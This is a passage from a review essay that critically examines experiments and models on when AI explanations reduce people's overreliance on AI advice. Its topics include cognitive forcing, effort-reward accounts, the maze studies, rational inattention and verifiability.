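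There is better evidence that format matters. Spillner and colleagues' study of student drop-outs presented the same kind of information, feature weights, as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a paragraph of text. When the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, the odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with text as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. Highlights had no clear effect. Among participants who read text, those with no experience of AI switched in 77% of the cases where the AI was right and 73% of those where it was wrong. For those with experience, the corresponding figures were 51% and 37%. These breakdowns are exploratory, but the small difference among inexperienced participants is what one would expect if the text persuaded them without informing them.

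### Forcing people to think

Doctors sometimes use checklists or a "diagnostic time-out" to interrupt a hasty judgement. Buçinca and colleagues call such devices cognitive forcing functions, and tested three of them on people receiving AI advice. The 199 participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a lower-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

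Some participants worked without AI. Others saw its suggestions and explanations immediately, in some cases with a note of how confident it was. The forcing designs delayed the advice in different ways:

- **On demand:** participants saw the advice only if they clicked a button.
- **Update:** participants answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** participants waited 30 seconds for the advice while the AI supposedly processed the image.

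The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The first row can be calculated from the next two because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals.

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

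The middle column is some of the best evidence that people neglect what explanations contain. The AI was wrong because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, and the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Anyone who compared the list with the picture could have noticed what was missing. Yet only 8% chose correctly, compared with 49% without help.

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by 16 points, as the theory predicts. Participants' accuracy rose 19 points on the meals where the AI was wrong but fell about five points on the much more numerous meals where it was right, so overall accuracy barely changed. In signal detection terms, participants became somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong (d′ rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5) and less willing to follow advice in general (c rose from roughly −0.5 to −0.2). When Buçinca and colleagues counted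 only cases where participants copied both parts of the AI's wrong suggestion, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

It is less clear that forcing made anyone study the explanations. Someone who never clicked the button couldn't copy the AI, and someone who had already answered may have stuck with that answer out of stubbornness. People in the waiting condition had 30 seconds to think about the meal. The experiment can't show whether the explanations contributed anything, because it didn't test the forcing designs without them. Participants also found the task no more difficult with forcing than without it (2.84 and 2.86 on a five-point scale), which is odd if forcing made them think harder. Forcing might work simply by making it less convenient to copy the AI, which would fit the cost-benefit view in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI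 systems during decision-making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023).

Buçinca and colleagues also report a trade-off between performance and popularity. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but either difference could be due to chance. The evidence for the trade-off is mainly correlational. People who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. That might be because pleasant designs make people careless, or because people who never notice the AI's mistakes have no reason to dislike it.

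The same reasoning casts doubt on many other experiments, including the wine and mushroom experiments in the previous section. People asked to predict an AI's answer have to study the explanation, so the task itself acts as a strong form of forcing. Buçinca and colleagues warn that such experiments will make explanations look more useful than they are when people make their own decisions.

A gentler approach is to leave out part of the explanation, so that people have to work out the rest themselves. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and one in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Each person saw an AI's suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations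 reduced it more.

This is a mixed result for the theory. If people's main problem is that they don't think, an explanation that leaves some of the reasoning to them should help more than a complete one, but the additional information helped more than the gap did. People can also check the answers in both tasks themselves, by adding up the lengths of a path or rereading a sentence, so a full explanation may have prompted them to think without forcing them to.

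### People who enjoy thinking

Need for cognition is a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys mental effort. Psychologists measure it with a short questionnaire. People who score high tend to seek out more information and process it more deeply, while those who score low rely more on surface cues. The theory therefore seems to predict that high scorers will benefit more from explanations. Its prediction about forcing is less clear, since high scorers might benefit more because they use the time better, or less because they were already thinking carefully.

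Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing helped high scorers more. But when the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient by almost the same amount in both groups, from 8% to 29% for high scorers and from 9% to 26% for low scorers. The conclusion depends more on the complete two-part decision, where high scorers improved from 2% to 11% and low scorers from 3% to 6%. Only the high scorers' gain was significant, but that doesn't establish that the two gains differed.

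More surprisingly, at baseline, with immediate explanations, people who scored high on enjoyment of thinking followed the AI's wrong suggestion 77% of the time, compared with 50% for low scorers. Low scorers weren't better at spotting errors, since they were just as unlikely to find the right answer and more often picked another wrong ingredient.

Later studies had conflicting results. In the partial-explanation experiments, high scorers benefited more from explanations. In the loan experiment in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, high and low scorers who saw explanations were about equally accurate (p = 0.78) and found the task about equally difficult (p = 0.47). The researchers had expected low scorers to pay more attention to the AI's prediction and confidence than to its explanation. Both groups said the explanation influenced them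 more, though they may have been wrong about this.

*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed data from that experiment and a similar one on job applications, with 242 participants in total. It compared feature-based explanations of a single case with summaries of how the model works in general, when the AI was wrong and expressed low confidence. According to the text, feature-based explanations reduced overreliance among low scorers from about 28% to 11% and increased it among high scorers from 17% to about 24%.

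If this is right, the trait can have the opposite effect to the one the theory suggests. But the result comes from only 133 decisions and is only just significant (p = 0.041). The paper also inconsistently describes the need-for-cognition variable as both a median split and a continuous score. The published coefficients imply much higher rates of overreliance for the hiring task, with a fall from about 81% to 62% among low scorers and a rise from 67% to 80% among high scorers. The direction is the same, but the size of the effect is unclear.

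The disagreement may come partly from the tasks and partly from the small number of wrong recommendations in each experiment. At present, need for cognition is a poor basis for deciding who should see which explanation.

### Trust and responsibility as shortcuts

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) investigated how an explanation could both encourage and undermine careful thought at the same time. They asked 200 people to judge whether used cars were worth more than $15,000. People could revise each judgement after seeing advice from an AI that was right half the time, and about half the participants also saw feature-based explanations. Afterwards, everyone rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome.

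In Matschak and colleagues' statistical model, explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which had two opposing effects on how often people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. The direct effect was less switching (−0.26). But people who found the AI transparent also thought it more competent and gave it more of the responsibility, and both were associated with more switching (+0.43 together). The net effect was more switching (+0.17). Matschak and colleagues see the direct effect as a sign of reflection, and trust and responsibility as shortcuts that reduce scrutiny.

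The idea of responsibility usefully adds to the trust accounts. A loan officer might doubt the software but still follow it because she feels that a bad loan would be the software's fault. However, the evidence for the model is weaker than it appears. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, so the links between transparency, trust, responsibility and switching are correlations. The explanations had a correlation of only 0.105 with switching to wrong answers and 0.039 with switching to right ones, and in a sample of 200 either could be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that explanations made decisions worse.

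The total effect of transparency on switching to right answers was also +0.17. People who found the AI transparent were more willing to change their minds but no better at judging when they should.

### The need to measure engagement

Matschak and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure System 1 or System 2 thinking directly and used the theory only to interpret their results. Most of this research does the same, which makes the theory very hard to refute. It can explain an increase in following wrong advice by saying that explanations served as a shortcut, and a decrease by saying that they prompted reflection. Cau and Spano suggest that high scorers followed more wrong advice because they thought deeply about the explanations and talked themselves into believing them, but deep thought would also have explained the opposite result.

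To avoid this, researchers need a measure of engagement that doesn't depend on the decision, such as reading time, eye movements or whether people open an explanation at all. Reading time is the easiest to record, but it is ambiguous. Spillner and colleagues' participants spent four times as long on advice with a text explanation as on advice with none, largely because text takes longer to read, but text also changed their minds more often than any other format. In the persuasion experiment, people took longest to decide after reading the extreme explanations, which could mean they were scrutinising them or were confused.

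The elaboration likelihood model suggests a stricter test. An experimenter could give people explanations of the same length and format, some with good reasons and some with poor ones. The experimenter would also give a random subset of readers more cause to pay attention, for instance by telling them that they will have to justify their decisions, and would use reading times to check whether this worked. The quality of the reasons should then strongly affect how much the attentive readers rely on the AI, and have little effect on the others. If poor reasons swayed both groups equally, that would count against the model, because the groups were set in advance and not by deciding afterwards who had been thinking carefully.

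## Accounts based on effort and reward

In accounts based on effort and reward, people follow wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the effort, so an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking worthwhile. Dual-process accounts treat overreliance as a lapse that people could avoid by thinking harder, but people may also have good reasons not to. Software that is usually right saves a loan officer a lot of work, and studying 40 explanations by Friday may take more effort than catching a few errors is worth.

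Vasconcelos and colleagues developed this idea in reply to researchers who saw overreliance as an inevitable result of how people think. As a counterexample, they point out that people rarely accept an automatically suggested reply when writing an important email to their boss. In their framework, which comes from behavioural economics, people weigh costs and benefits largely without noticing and choose whatever seems most worthwhile.

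### Relying, working alone and checking

Someone who receives advice can rely on it, do the task alone, or check the advice, perhaps with the help of an explanation. The value of each option is

value = (chance of being right × reward) − effort

with reward and effort in the same units. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this comparison in words, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and relying on it takes no effort. A person who works alone or checks the advice is right 95% of the time. On a hard task, working alone costs 3 and checking with a good explanation costs 1. On an easy task, each costs 0.5.

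| | Rely | Work alone | Check with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, reward 10 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Easy task, reward 10 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Hard task, reward 30 | 24.0 | 25.5 | 27.5 |

Without an explanation, checking the answer to the hard task means solving it, so at a reward of 10 the person relies on the AI and follows all its wrong advice. A good explanation makes checking worth 8.5 to her, which is more than relying is worth, so she starts checking. On the easy task she would do the work anyway, so the explanation changes nothing. At a reward of 30, working alone on the hard task is worth more to her than relying on the AI even without an explanation, so the explanation saves her effort but doesn't reduce overreliance.

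Checking makes her right 15 percentage points more often, which is worth 1.5 when the reward is 10, so an explanation that took 2 units of effort to check would not help her. If it takes 1 unit, checking is better than relying once the reward exceeds about 6.7, and working alone is better than relying once the reward exceeds 20. The explanation reduces overreliance only when the reward is between those two values. A better AI also makes checking less worthwhile. If it were right 90% of the time, relying would be worth 9.0, and she would stop checking and follow all its remaining errors.

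Vasconcelos and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why so many experiments found no benefit from explanations. An explanation doesn't make it easier to be right when checking it takes as much effort as doing the task. For example, reading an AI's explanation of its answer to a comprehension question takes about as much effort as reading the passage. They suggest that cognitive forcing works differently, by making it take more effort to rely on the AI.

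Researchers can use this argument, like Gregor and Benbasat's prediction about effort, to explain away almost any null result unless they measure the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that an earlier study found no benefit because one of its tasks was too easy and the explanations for another were too complicated. Timing how long people take to solve each task and check each explanation would help test this.

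### When the employer has more at stake

A correct decision may be worth 30 to the bank but only 10 to the loan officer. She will then rely on the software in a hard case without an explanation, even though the bank would prefer her to do the work herself. Her choice is reasonable given her rewards, and training her to think more carefully wouldn't change those rewards.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put this into a formula for someone who either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem alone. She accepts if

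P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

where P(AI) and P(H) are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is her effort, γ the reward for a right answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. With the numbers above and no penalty, the cut-off is 0.95 − 3/10, or 0.65. A person who is right 95% of the time would thus follow an AI that is right only 65% of the time. At a reward of 30 the cut-off rises to 0.85. The gap disappears if the employer pays a bonus of λ / P(H), here about 3.2, for each problem she solves correctly herself.

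Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses on 180 people who classified 30 distorted images. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they chose to solve the problem themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for solving it themselves, but only on images where the AI had low confidence. The most anyone could earn was £1.80 in every group. The third group's targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved joint performance, while the second group's fixed bonus led people to chase the extra money, which reduced accuracy.

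The experiment shows that pay can change reliance even when the AI stays the same. But the targeted bonus may also have worked as a hint, because it was available only where the AI was less likely to be right. Everyone could see the AI's confidence, but the bonus may have drawn more attention to it.

### Five maze studies

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their framework on 731 people recruited online. Each maze had four exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. In most conditions with an explanation, a highlighted line on the maze showed the AI's path. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall. Participants practised with feedback, first alone and then with the AI, but got no feedback during the test.

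- **Study 1** (340 people) varied the size of the maze and whether participants saw the highlighted path. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. Half the participants did easy and medium mazes, and the other half did hard ones.
- **Study 2** (340 people, 170 of them new) compared the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, left, up, right".
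- **Study 3** (286 people, 31 of them new) added two explanations for hard mazes that made errors more obvious. In one, the path stopped at the wall. In the other, it turned blue after crossing the wall.
- **Study 4** (114 people) paid 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the test and 50 cents in the other. All the mazes were hard, and half the participants saw highlighted paths.
- **Study 5** (76 people) measured how much money participants would give up to get an explanation.

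For the first four studies, the table shows how many times higher the odds of following wrong advice were in the first condition than in the second. The published estimates appear to be differences in log odds, converted here to odds ratios. For example, if 20% of people with an explanation followed wrong advice, an odds ratio of 5.7 would mean that about 59% of those without one did.

| Study | Comparison | Mazes | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
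|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No explanation against highlighted path | Easy | 1.2 (0.2 to 8.8) |
| 1 | No explanation against highlighted path | Medium | 2.5 (0.7 to 8.0) |
| 1 | No explanation against highlighted path | Hard | 5.7 (2.4 to 16) |
| 2 | Written directions against highlighted path | Medium | 5.1 (1.7 to 16) |
| 2 | Written directions against highlighted path | Hard | 5.1 (2.0 to 13) |
| 3 | No explanation against path that stops at the wall | Hard | 28 (3.7 to 213) |
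| 4 | 1-cent bonus against 50-cent bonus | Hard | 2.5 (1.5 to 4.3) |
| 4 | No explanation against highlighted path | Hard | 12 (5.6 to 29) |

### Did difficulty matter?

As predicted, explanations reduced overreliance on hard mazes, and Study 4 replicated the result with new participants. In an exploratory analysis of Study 1, explanations also raised accuracy on hard mazes, so people hadn't simply become more suspicious of the AI.

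Vasconcelos and colleagues also expected explanations to reduce overreliance in medium mazes, but this prediction failed. They suggest that the mazes may not have been hard enough. Yet without explanations, the odds of following wrong advice were about 50 times as high in medium mazes as in easy ones. The study may also have missed a real benefit, since the estimate is in the predicted direction and its interval is wide. *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier workshop paper on the same experiment, says in a caption that explanations did help in medium mazes, but the estimates in its text are the same as the later paper's and don't support this.

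The result for easy mazes is even less informative. The researchers chose easy mazes that everyone in a pretest had solved, which left little overreliance for an explanation to reduce. The interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one on hard mazes. The estimated effects rise with difficulty, but these comparisons don't establish that explanations help more as tasks get harder, which is the framework's most distinctive prediction.

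The study also did not find that need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys mental effort, changed how much explanations helped on hard mazes. An exploratory analysis of medium-difficulty mazes suggested that explanations helped people who enjoyed thinking less than they helped others, perhaps because those people were already checking the AI's answers.

### The cost of checking

Study 2 tests the effect of checking effort more directly, because the AI's route was the same in both conditions and only how it was shown differed. Highlighted paths led to less overreliance than written directions on both medium and hard mazes. In exploratory comparisons, written directions did no better or worse than no explanation. This counts against the idea that any explanation, however unhelpful, makes people trust the AI more.

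However, cognitive fit theory makes the same prediction, because finding a way through a maze is a spatial task and people have to translate a list of directions into a path. According to fit theory, the errors arise in the translation, whereas under the effort account they arise because people decide not to translate.

Nobody in Study 3 followed wrong advice when the path turned blue after crossing a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to agree with an AI when they know it is wrong. But only 15 people saw this explanation, and it in effect marked the AI's errors for them. A real AI that could detect that its path had crossed a wall could have looked for another path.

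### Money and other rewards

In Study 4, the larger bonus was 50 times the smaller one, but it reduced overreliance less than the highlighted path did. In Studies 1 to 3, participants earned a flat $4 whether their answers were right or wrong. If money were the only reward, under the formula they would have had no reason to check anything, yet explanations still reduced overreliance on hard mazes. People must also have cared about doing well or enjoyed the task, as a few participants said they did, so the reward in the formula includes motives that nobody measured.

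The worked example also implies that explanations should stop reducing overreliance once the reward is high enough for people to solve the maze themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues don't test this prediction, because they report the effects of the bonus and the explanation separately. The fifty-cent bonus may not have been enough to make anyone solve a 50-by-50 maze alone.

Study 5 adapted a method psychologists use to measure how much reward people will give up to avoid mental effort. Participants chose between a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and a maze with the suggestion and an explanation, for fewer credits. The offer changed with each choice, and after five choices the study took the credits a person was willing to give up as the value of the explanation. People gave up about 17 more credits for highlighted paths on medium mazes than on easy ones (95% interval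 5 to 29), and about 19 more for highlighted paths than for written directions (10 to 28).

These prices fit the framework but don't show that people weigh effort against reward when deciding whether to rely on advice. Participants earned credits only for correct answers, so they might have valued an explanation because it improved their accuracy, saved them effort, or both. Most theories would also predict that people pay more for help that is easier to use.

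### Holding trust constant

A trust account could explain some of these results if explanations or bonuses changed how much people trusted the AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to prevent such changes by removing things known to affect trust. They always called the system "the AI" and gave it no human features. They described its answers as suggestions that participants could reject, gave no information about its accuracy, and withheld feedback during the test so that nobody would see the AI proved wrong.

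These steps probably made trust more similar across the groups at the start, but they couldn't stop the explanations from changing it. Someone who sees a path go through a wall has good reason to trust that suggestion less. Practice may have affected trust too, because the AI made mistakes during it and participants with explanations could see what had gone wrong. To hold trust constant, the researchers would have had to show that it was equal across conditions, ideally for each suggestion.

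The bonus result doesn't rule out the trust accounts either. In these accounts, higher stakes raise the level of trust a person needs before acting on advice. A larger bonus could therefore have made people reject more advice without making them check it. Measuring how often people follow right and wrong advice, and how long they spend checking it, would help to separate these explanations.

### From mazes to loans

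Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes because they needed a task that required no expertise, allowed several kinds of explanation, and could be made easier or harder. They also wanted more than two possible answers. Someone guessing at random would match half the AI's wrong answers in a yes-or-no task, but only a quarter in a maze with four exits.

They compare the mazes to chess, where an AI might suggest a move and show how the game could continue. The comparison is imperfect because a chess player can check that each move in the sequence is legal but may still not know whether the final position is good, whereas an unbroken path to a maze's exit proves that the answer is right.

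In loan decisions, feature weights show why the software predicted a default, but even a careful reader can't use them to prove whether the applicant will repay. If checking them raised a loan officer's accuracy from 80% to only 82%, with a reward of 10 for a correct decision and an effort of 1, checking would be worth 7.2 and relying on the software would be worth 8. The framework can therefore explain why explanations that work in mazes fail elsewhere, but the reason would be that checking improves accuracy too little, not that it takes too much effort.

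The maze explanations were also perfect. Every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake, and every right one came with a correct path. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real AI systems don't provide such explanations, and that results may differ when the stakes are high or no answer is clearly correct. Their participants also learned through practice how much effort checking took and how often the AI failed, whereas a loan officer with a new system has to guess whether an explanation is worth reading before she reads it.

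### A model of limited attention

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, also starts from the idea that thinking takes effort, but reaches a less favourable conclusion about explanations. In its model, the decision maker chooses how closely to study each case, rather than choosing between separate strategies, and stops when further certainty isn't worth the attention. Economists call this rational inattention, and *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) traces the approach to a model by Sims.

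The model has four parts:

1. **The machine.** It is either good, and always right, or poor, and no better than a coin flip. If the chance that it is good is 60%, it is right 80% of the time overall.
2. **The explanation.** It indicates whether the machine is good or poor. The level of explainability is the chance that this indication is correct, from 50% (useless) to 100% (perfect).
3. **The person's belief.** She combines what she already knew with the machine's prediction and the explanation to judge how likely each answer is.
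4. **Attention.** She can then study the case itself, at a cost of λ for each unit of uncertainty she removes. Uncertainty here means entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is the probability she gives to one of the two answers. It is highest at 50% and zero when she is certain. Time pressure and complexity raise λ.

If a right answer is worth 1, she studies the case until her confidence reaches

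e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1)

This comes to about 90% when λ is 0.46 and 82% when λ is 0.66. If she is already more confident than that, she decides at once.

Suppose the two answers are equally likely beforehand, and the machine has a 60% chance of being good. The table applies the formulas of Boyacı and colleagues to a weak explanation, with 60% explainability, and a strong one, with 90%. A person stops at 90% confidence when they have enough time and at 82% when they are short of time.

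| | No explanation | Weak explanation | Strong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time: correct decisions (of 100) | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.8 |
| Enough time: wrong advice followed | 8.8 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| Enough time: right advice rejected | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Enough time: effort (no explanation = 100) | 100 | 96 | 86 |
| Short of time: correct decisions (of 100) | 82.0 | 83.4 | 90.4 |
| Short of time: wrong advice followed | 17.4 | 15.7 | 6.6 |
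| Short of time: right advice rejected | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Short of time: effort (no explanation = 100) | 100 | 150 | 306 |

When people have enough time, a weak explanation saves effort without changing their decisions. Suppose the AI's prediction alone makes a person 80% confident. A favourable explanation raises her confidence to 85%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 75%. She studies the case until she is 90% confident either way, so she makes as many errors as before but, on average, needs slightly less further information.

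A strong explanation changes her decisions. If it is favourable, she is 97% confident in the advice and follows it at once. If it is unfavourable, her confidence falls to 57% and she studies the case almost from scratch. She follows wrong advice less often because she no longer trusts a poor machine by default. But a poor machine is still right half the time, so she also rejects right advice more often. The gain is larger than the loss, so her accuracy rises.

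The extra effort appears when she is short of time. With only a prediction, she starts at 80% confidence, stops at 82% and hardly looks at the case. With a strong explanation, she learns in 42% of cases that the machine's prediction is probably a guess, and she then has a lot of work to do. *Beyond the Black Box* warns that explanations can add to the burden when people seem to need them most, under time pressure, on a complex task and with doubts about the machine. In an earlier model without explanations, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt found that accurate advice can make the most constrained people work harder.

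These results are derived mathematically from the model, not observed in people. They show what someone would do if she updated her beliefs correctly and allocated her attention perfectly. The model could fail if people misread explanations or don't know when to stop.

### Why the two accounts differ

Under both accounts, explanations reduce overreliance more when tasks are hard, and some explanations can increase effort. In the worked example, the explanation led the person to switch from relying on the AI, which took no effort, to checking, which took 1 unit of effort. The accounts differ when stakes are low. In the worked example, a person with less than about 6.7 to gain ignores the explanation, whereas in *Beyond the Black Box* explanations have more effect when less is at stake. The accounts differ mainly because they make different assumptions about the explanation.

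In the maze studies, an explanation lets the person check the particular answer, whereas in *Beyond the Black Box* it tells her how good the machine is, and she has to study the case to learn more about the answer. Boyacı and colleagues use the mazes to illustrate their model, but they treat a path through a wall as a sign that the machine is poor and its answer is as likely to be wrong as right. In the original studies, such a path appeared only when the answer was wrong, so participants could reject every suggestion that had one without rejecting any right answers. The increase in underreliance depends on bad explanations sometimes accompanying right answers, which may well happen in practice.

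The accounts also treat accuracy differently. The worked example fixes it at 95% for anyone who checks, so an explanation that reduces effort can change only which option a person chooses. In the attention model, a person can examine a case more or less closely, so a weak explanation can save effort without changing their decisions. A study that recorded only decisions would make that explanation look useless.

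Boyacı and colleagues initially assume that reading the explanation takes no effort, whereas Vasconcelos and colleagues make that effort central. When Boyacı and colleagues add reading effort to their model, the person uses the explanation only if the effort is below a threshold. They give written maze directions as an example of an explanation that takes effort to read. The revised model can explain why written directions in Study 2 had no more effect than giving no explanation.

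## Accounts based on checking and information

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that explanations lead to complementary performance only to the extent that they let a person verify the advice, which means establishing whether this particular answer is correct. A line drawn through a maze allows this, while a chart of feature weights shows only how the software arrived at its answer. Most explanations don't let people verify the advice, and in their view that is why most experiments have found so little benefit.

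In a rival account from decision theory, an explanation's value is how much it could improve people's decisions on average, so it might be worth having even if it never settles any individual case.

### Certificates, mazes and highlighted words

Fok and Weld compare a useful explanation to a certificate in computer science, which is evidence that makes a "yes" answer quick to confirm. One example is the problem of deciding whether 20 points, some of them joined by lines, can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. There are about 3.5 billion possible colourings, but checking a finished one only requires looking at each line once, so a colouring that works is a certificate. This problem is one of the NP-complete problems, for which certificates are quick to check but nobody knows a fast general way to find a solution.

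A highlighted path acts as a certificate for a maze. The comparison is loose, because computers solve ordinary mazes quickly, but a person can check a path much more easily than find one. A certificate can only prove that a solution exists, so a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way out.

If people can easily check an AI's answers, even an inaccurate AI can help. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that picks the right image category out of 1,000 only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let people recognise each right answer. Someone who is right 80% of the time on her own would accept those answers and classify the other images herself, which would make her right in 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% of cases. If the AI were as accurate as she is and its mistakes were independent of hers, she would be right in 96% of cases.

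Highlighted words can also let a reader verify an answer, but only for some questions. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader needs nothing else to check the answer. But suppose the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights a passage about wonderful special effects. The passage is real and positive, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The reader can find that out only by reading the review, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with. Whether an explanation lets a reader verify an answer therefore depends on the question as well as the format.

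Fok and Weld give two reasons why explanations like the second one seldom help. The AI may be wrong for a plausible reason, as with the film review, so the reader doesn't notice the error. Or the AI may be right for a bad reason, and the reader may reject a correct answer. Even if she avoids that mistake, she has to solve the problem from scratch.

Rationales have the same weakness. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, rationales led participants to follow right advice more often (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%) but not to correct wrong advice more often (37.7%, against 40.0%). If the rationales had let people verify the answers, participants should have corrected wrong advice more often.

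Many designers have instead aimed for faithfulness, meaning that the explanation accurately describes how the AI reached its answer. Fok and Weld consider this largely irrelevant to a single decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and work out a justification afterwards. Such a justification is unfaithful, but it is still useful if others can check it. Conversely, a full list of the weights in a large linear model describes the calculation exactly but is useless for checking the result. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help developers find faults, or help users learn over time what an AI can do.

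### Between proof and no help at all

No explanation can reveal an AI's errors if they are random or if nothing in the case bears on the outcome. In mazes and colouring puzzles, by contrast, an explanation can make the AI's answer easy to check. Most explanations fall between these extremes. Fok and Weld expect an explanation that highlights 90% of a maze path to be nearly as useful as a complete one, because it would still save most of the work.

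They also make predictions about a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the exit with the shortest route. They predict that showing a path to the recommended exit would not help much, because it gives no information about the other two. They conjecture that showing the shortest path to every exit would produce complementary performance. But someone who sees these three paths can only compare their lengths and must trust that no shorter path to any exit exists, so this explanation helps partly because she believes it.

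Verification also requires a person who can recognise a correct solution. Fok and Weld take this condition from research on human groups. The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis found that to solve a mathematical problem, a group needed only one member with the right answer, provided that member could demonstrate it to the others. The others had to know enough to recognise that the answer was correct, and the member who had it needed the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. Fok and Weld place loan decisions at the opposite extreme from mathematical problems, among judgements for which there may be no way to demonstrate that an answer is correct.

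### The table of 29 results

Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 results from 25 papers. For each result, they record whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether people and AI together did better than either alone.

| | Complementary performance | Ambiguous | No complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation enabled verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation did not | 0 | 3 | 21 |

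In the three ambiguous cases, people working with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. But they also did so when the AI gave only its answer and its confidence, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the explanation. Two of these results come from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which Fok and Weld co-wrote.

Without the ambiguous cases, the two columns match in all 26 remaining results. If someone had assigned the five "enabled verification" labels at random, the odds against a perfect match would be about 65,000 to one. The match is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but it might be due to how the labels were chosen. Fok and Weld assigned them themselves, to published studies whose results they could already see. They describe no written criteria or independent raters. Anyone who believes the theory and knows that an explanation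 worked will more easily see how people could have used it to verify the answer.

Some of Fok and Weld's labels look debatable. Two of the studies asked people multiple-choice questions about long documents and gave them rationales to help. Fok and Weld classify Parrish and colleagues' study, which failed, as not enabling verification, and Bowman and colleagues' study, which succeeded, as enabling it. The explanations in the successful study were interactive, and asking follow-up questions may well help people check an answer. But the theory did not identify interactivity as the dividing line beforehand. Fok and Weld also classify Bansal and colleagues' logic problems as unverifiable, although a logic problem is close to what Laughlin meant by a task with a demonstrable answer.

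The table's labels are also coarse. In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) gave trivia players a computer teammate that communicated its predictions through three kinds of interpretation, but the table lists all three as "rationale". They also set out to measure how much the interpretations improved human performance, and improving on what a person does alone is easier than beating both the person and the computer.

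The table is best read as a hypothesis that fits the results it came from. To test it, someone would have to rate the explanations in new studies without knowing the outcomes.

### Measuring verifiability

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to score the justifications that language models write. Raters judge whether an answer is correct, first from the answer alone and then with the justification. Zhu and colleagues sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether raters judged it correctly without the justification. The score is the raters' accuracy with the justification, averaged across the four groups. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, the same as guessing, however accurate the model is.

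The most accurate models tended to score lowest. On school mathematics problems, training one small model on people's preferences cut its score for the hardest-to-spot wrong answers from 0.72 to 0.60. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this training makes all justifications more fluent, including the bad ones. Strong models may also score lower because their remaining mistakes are on harder questions, where errors are harder to see.

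Language models gave most of these scores, and their ratings agreed only moderately with people's. Justifications didn't help in a test with 19 students, who judged 83.6% of answers correctly without them and 80.9% with them, a difference of about four judgements out of 152.

Two methods raised the scores. One compared the answer with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out inconsistencies, and the other added results from an external fact-check. Both improvements came from information that the original justification lacked, as the decision-theoretic account predicts. Rewriting the justifications in another style didn't raise the scores, and neither did wording that expressed the model's confidence more accurately.

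### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Two people with identical files apply for the same type of loan. The software recommends approving both, and the loan officer knows that it is right about 90% of the time on such applications, while she is right about 70%. She approves both. One applicant repays and the other defaults. If each case is judged by its outcome, she relied correctly on the recommendation for the applicant who repaid and over-relied on the one for the applicant who defaulted, although she had no way of telling the two applications apart.

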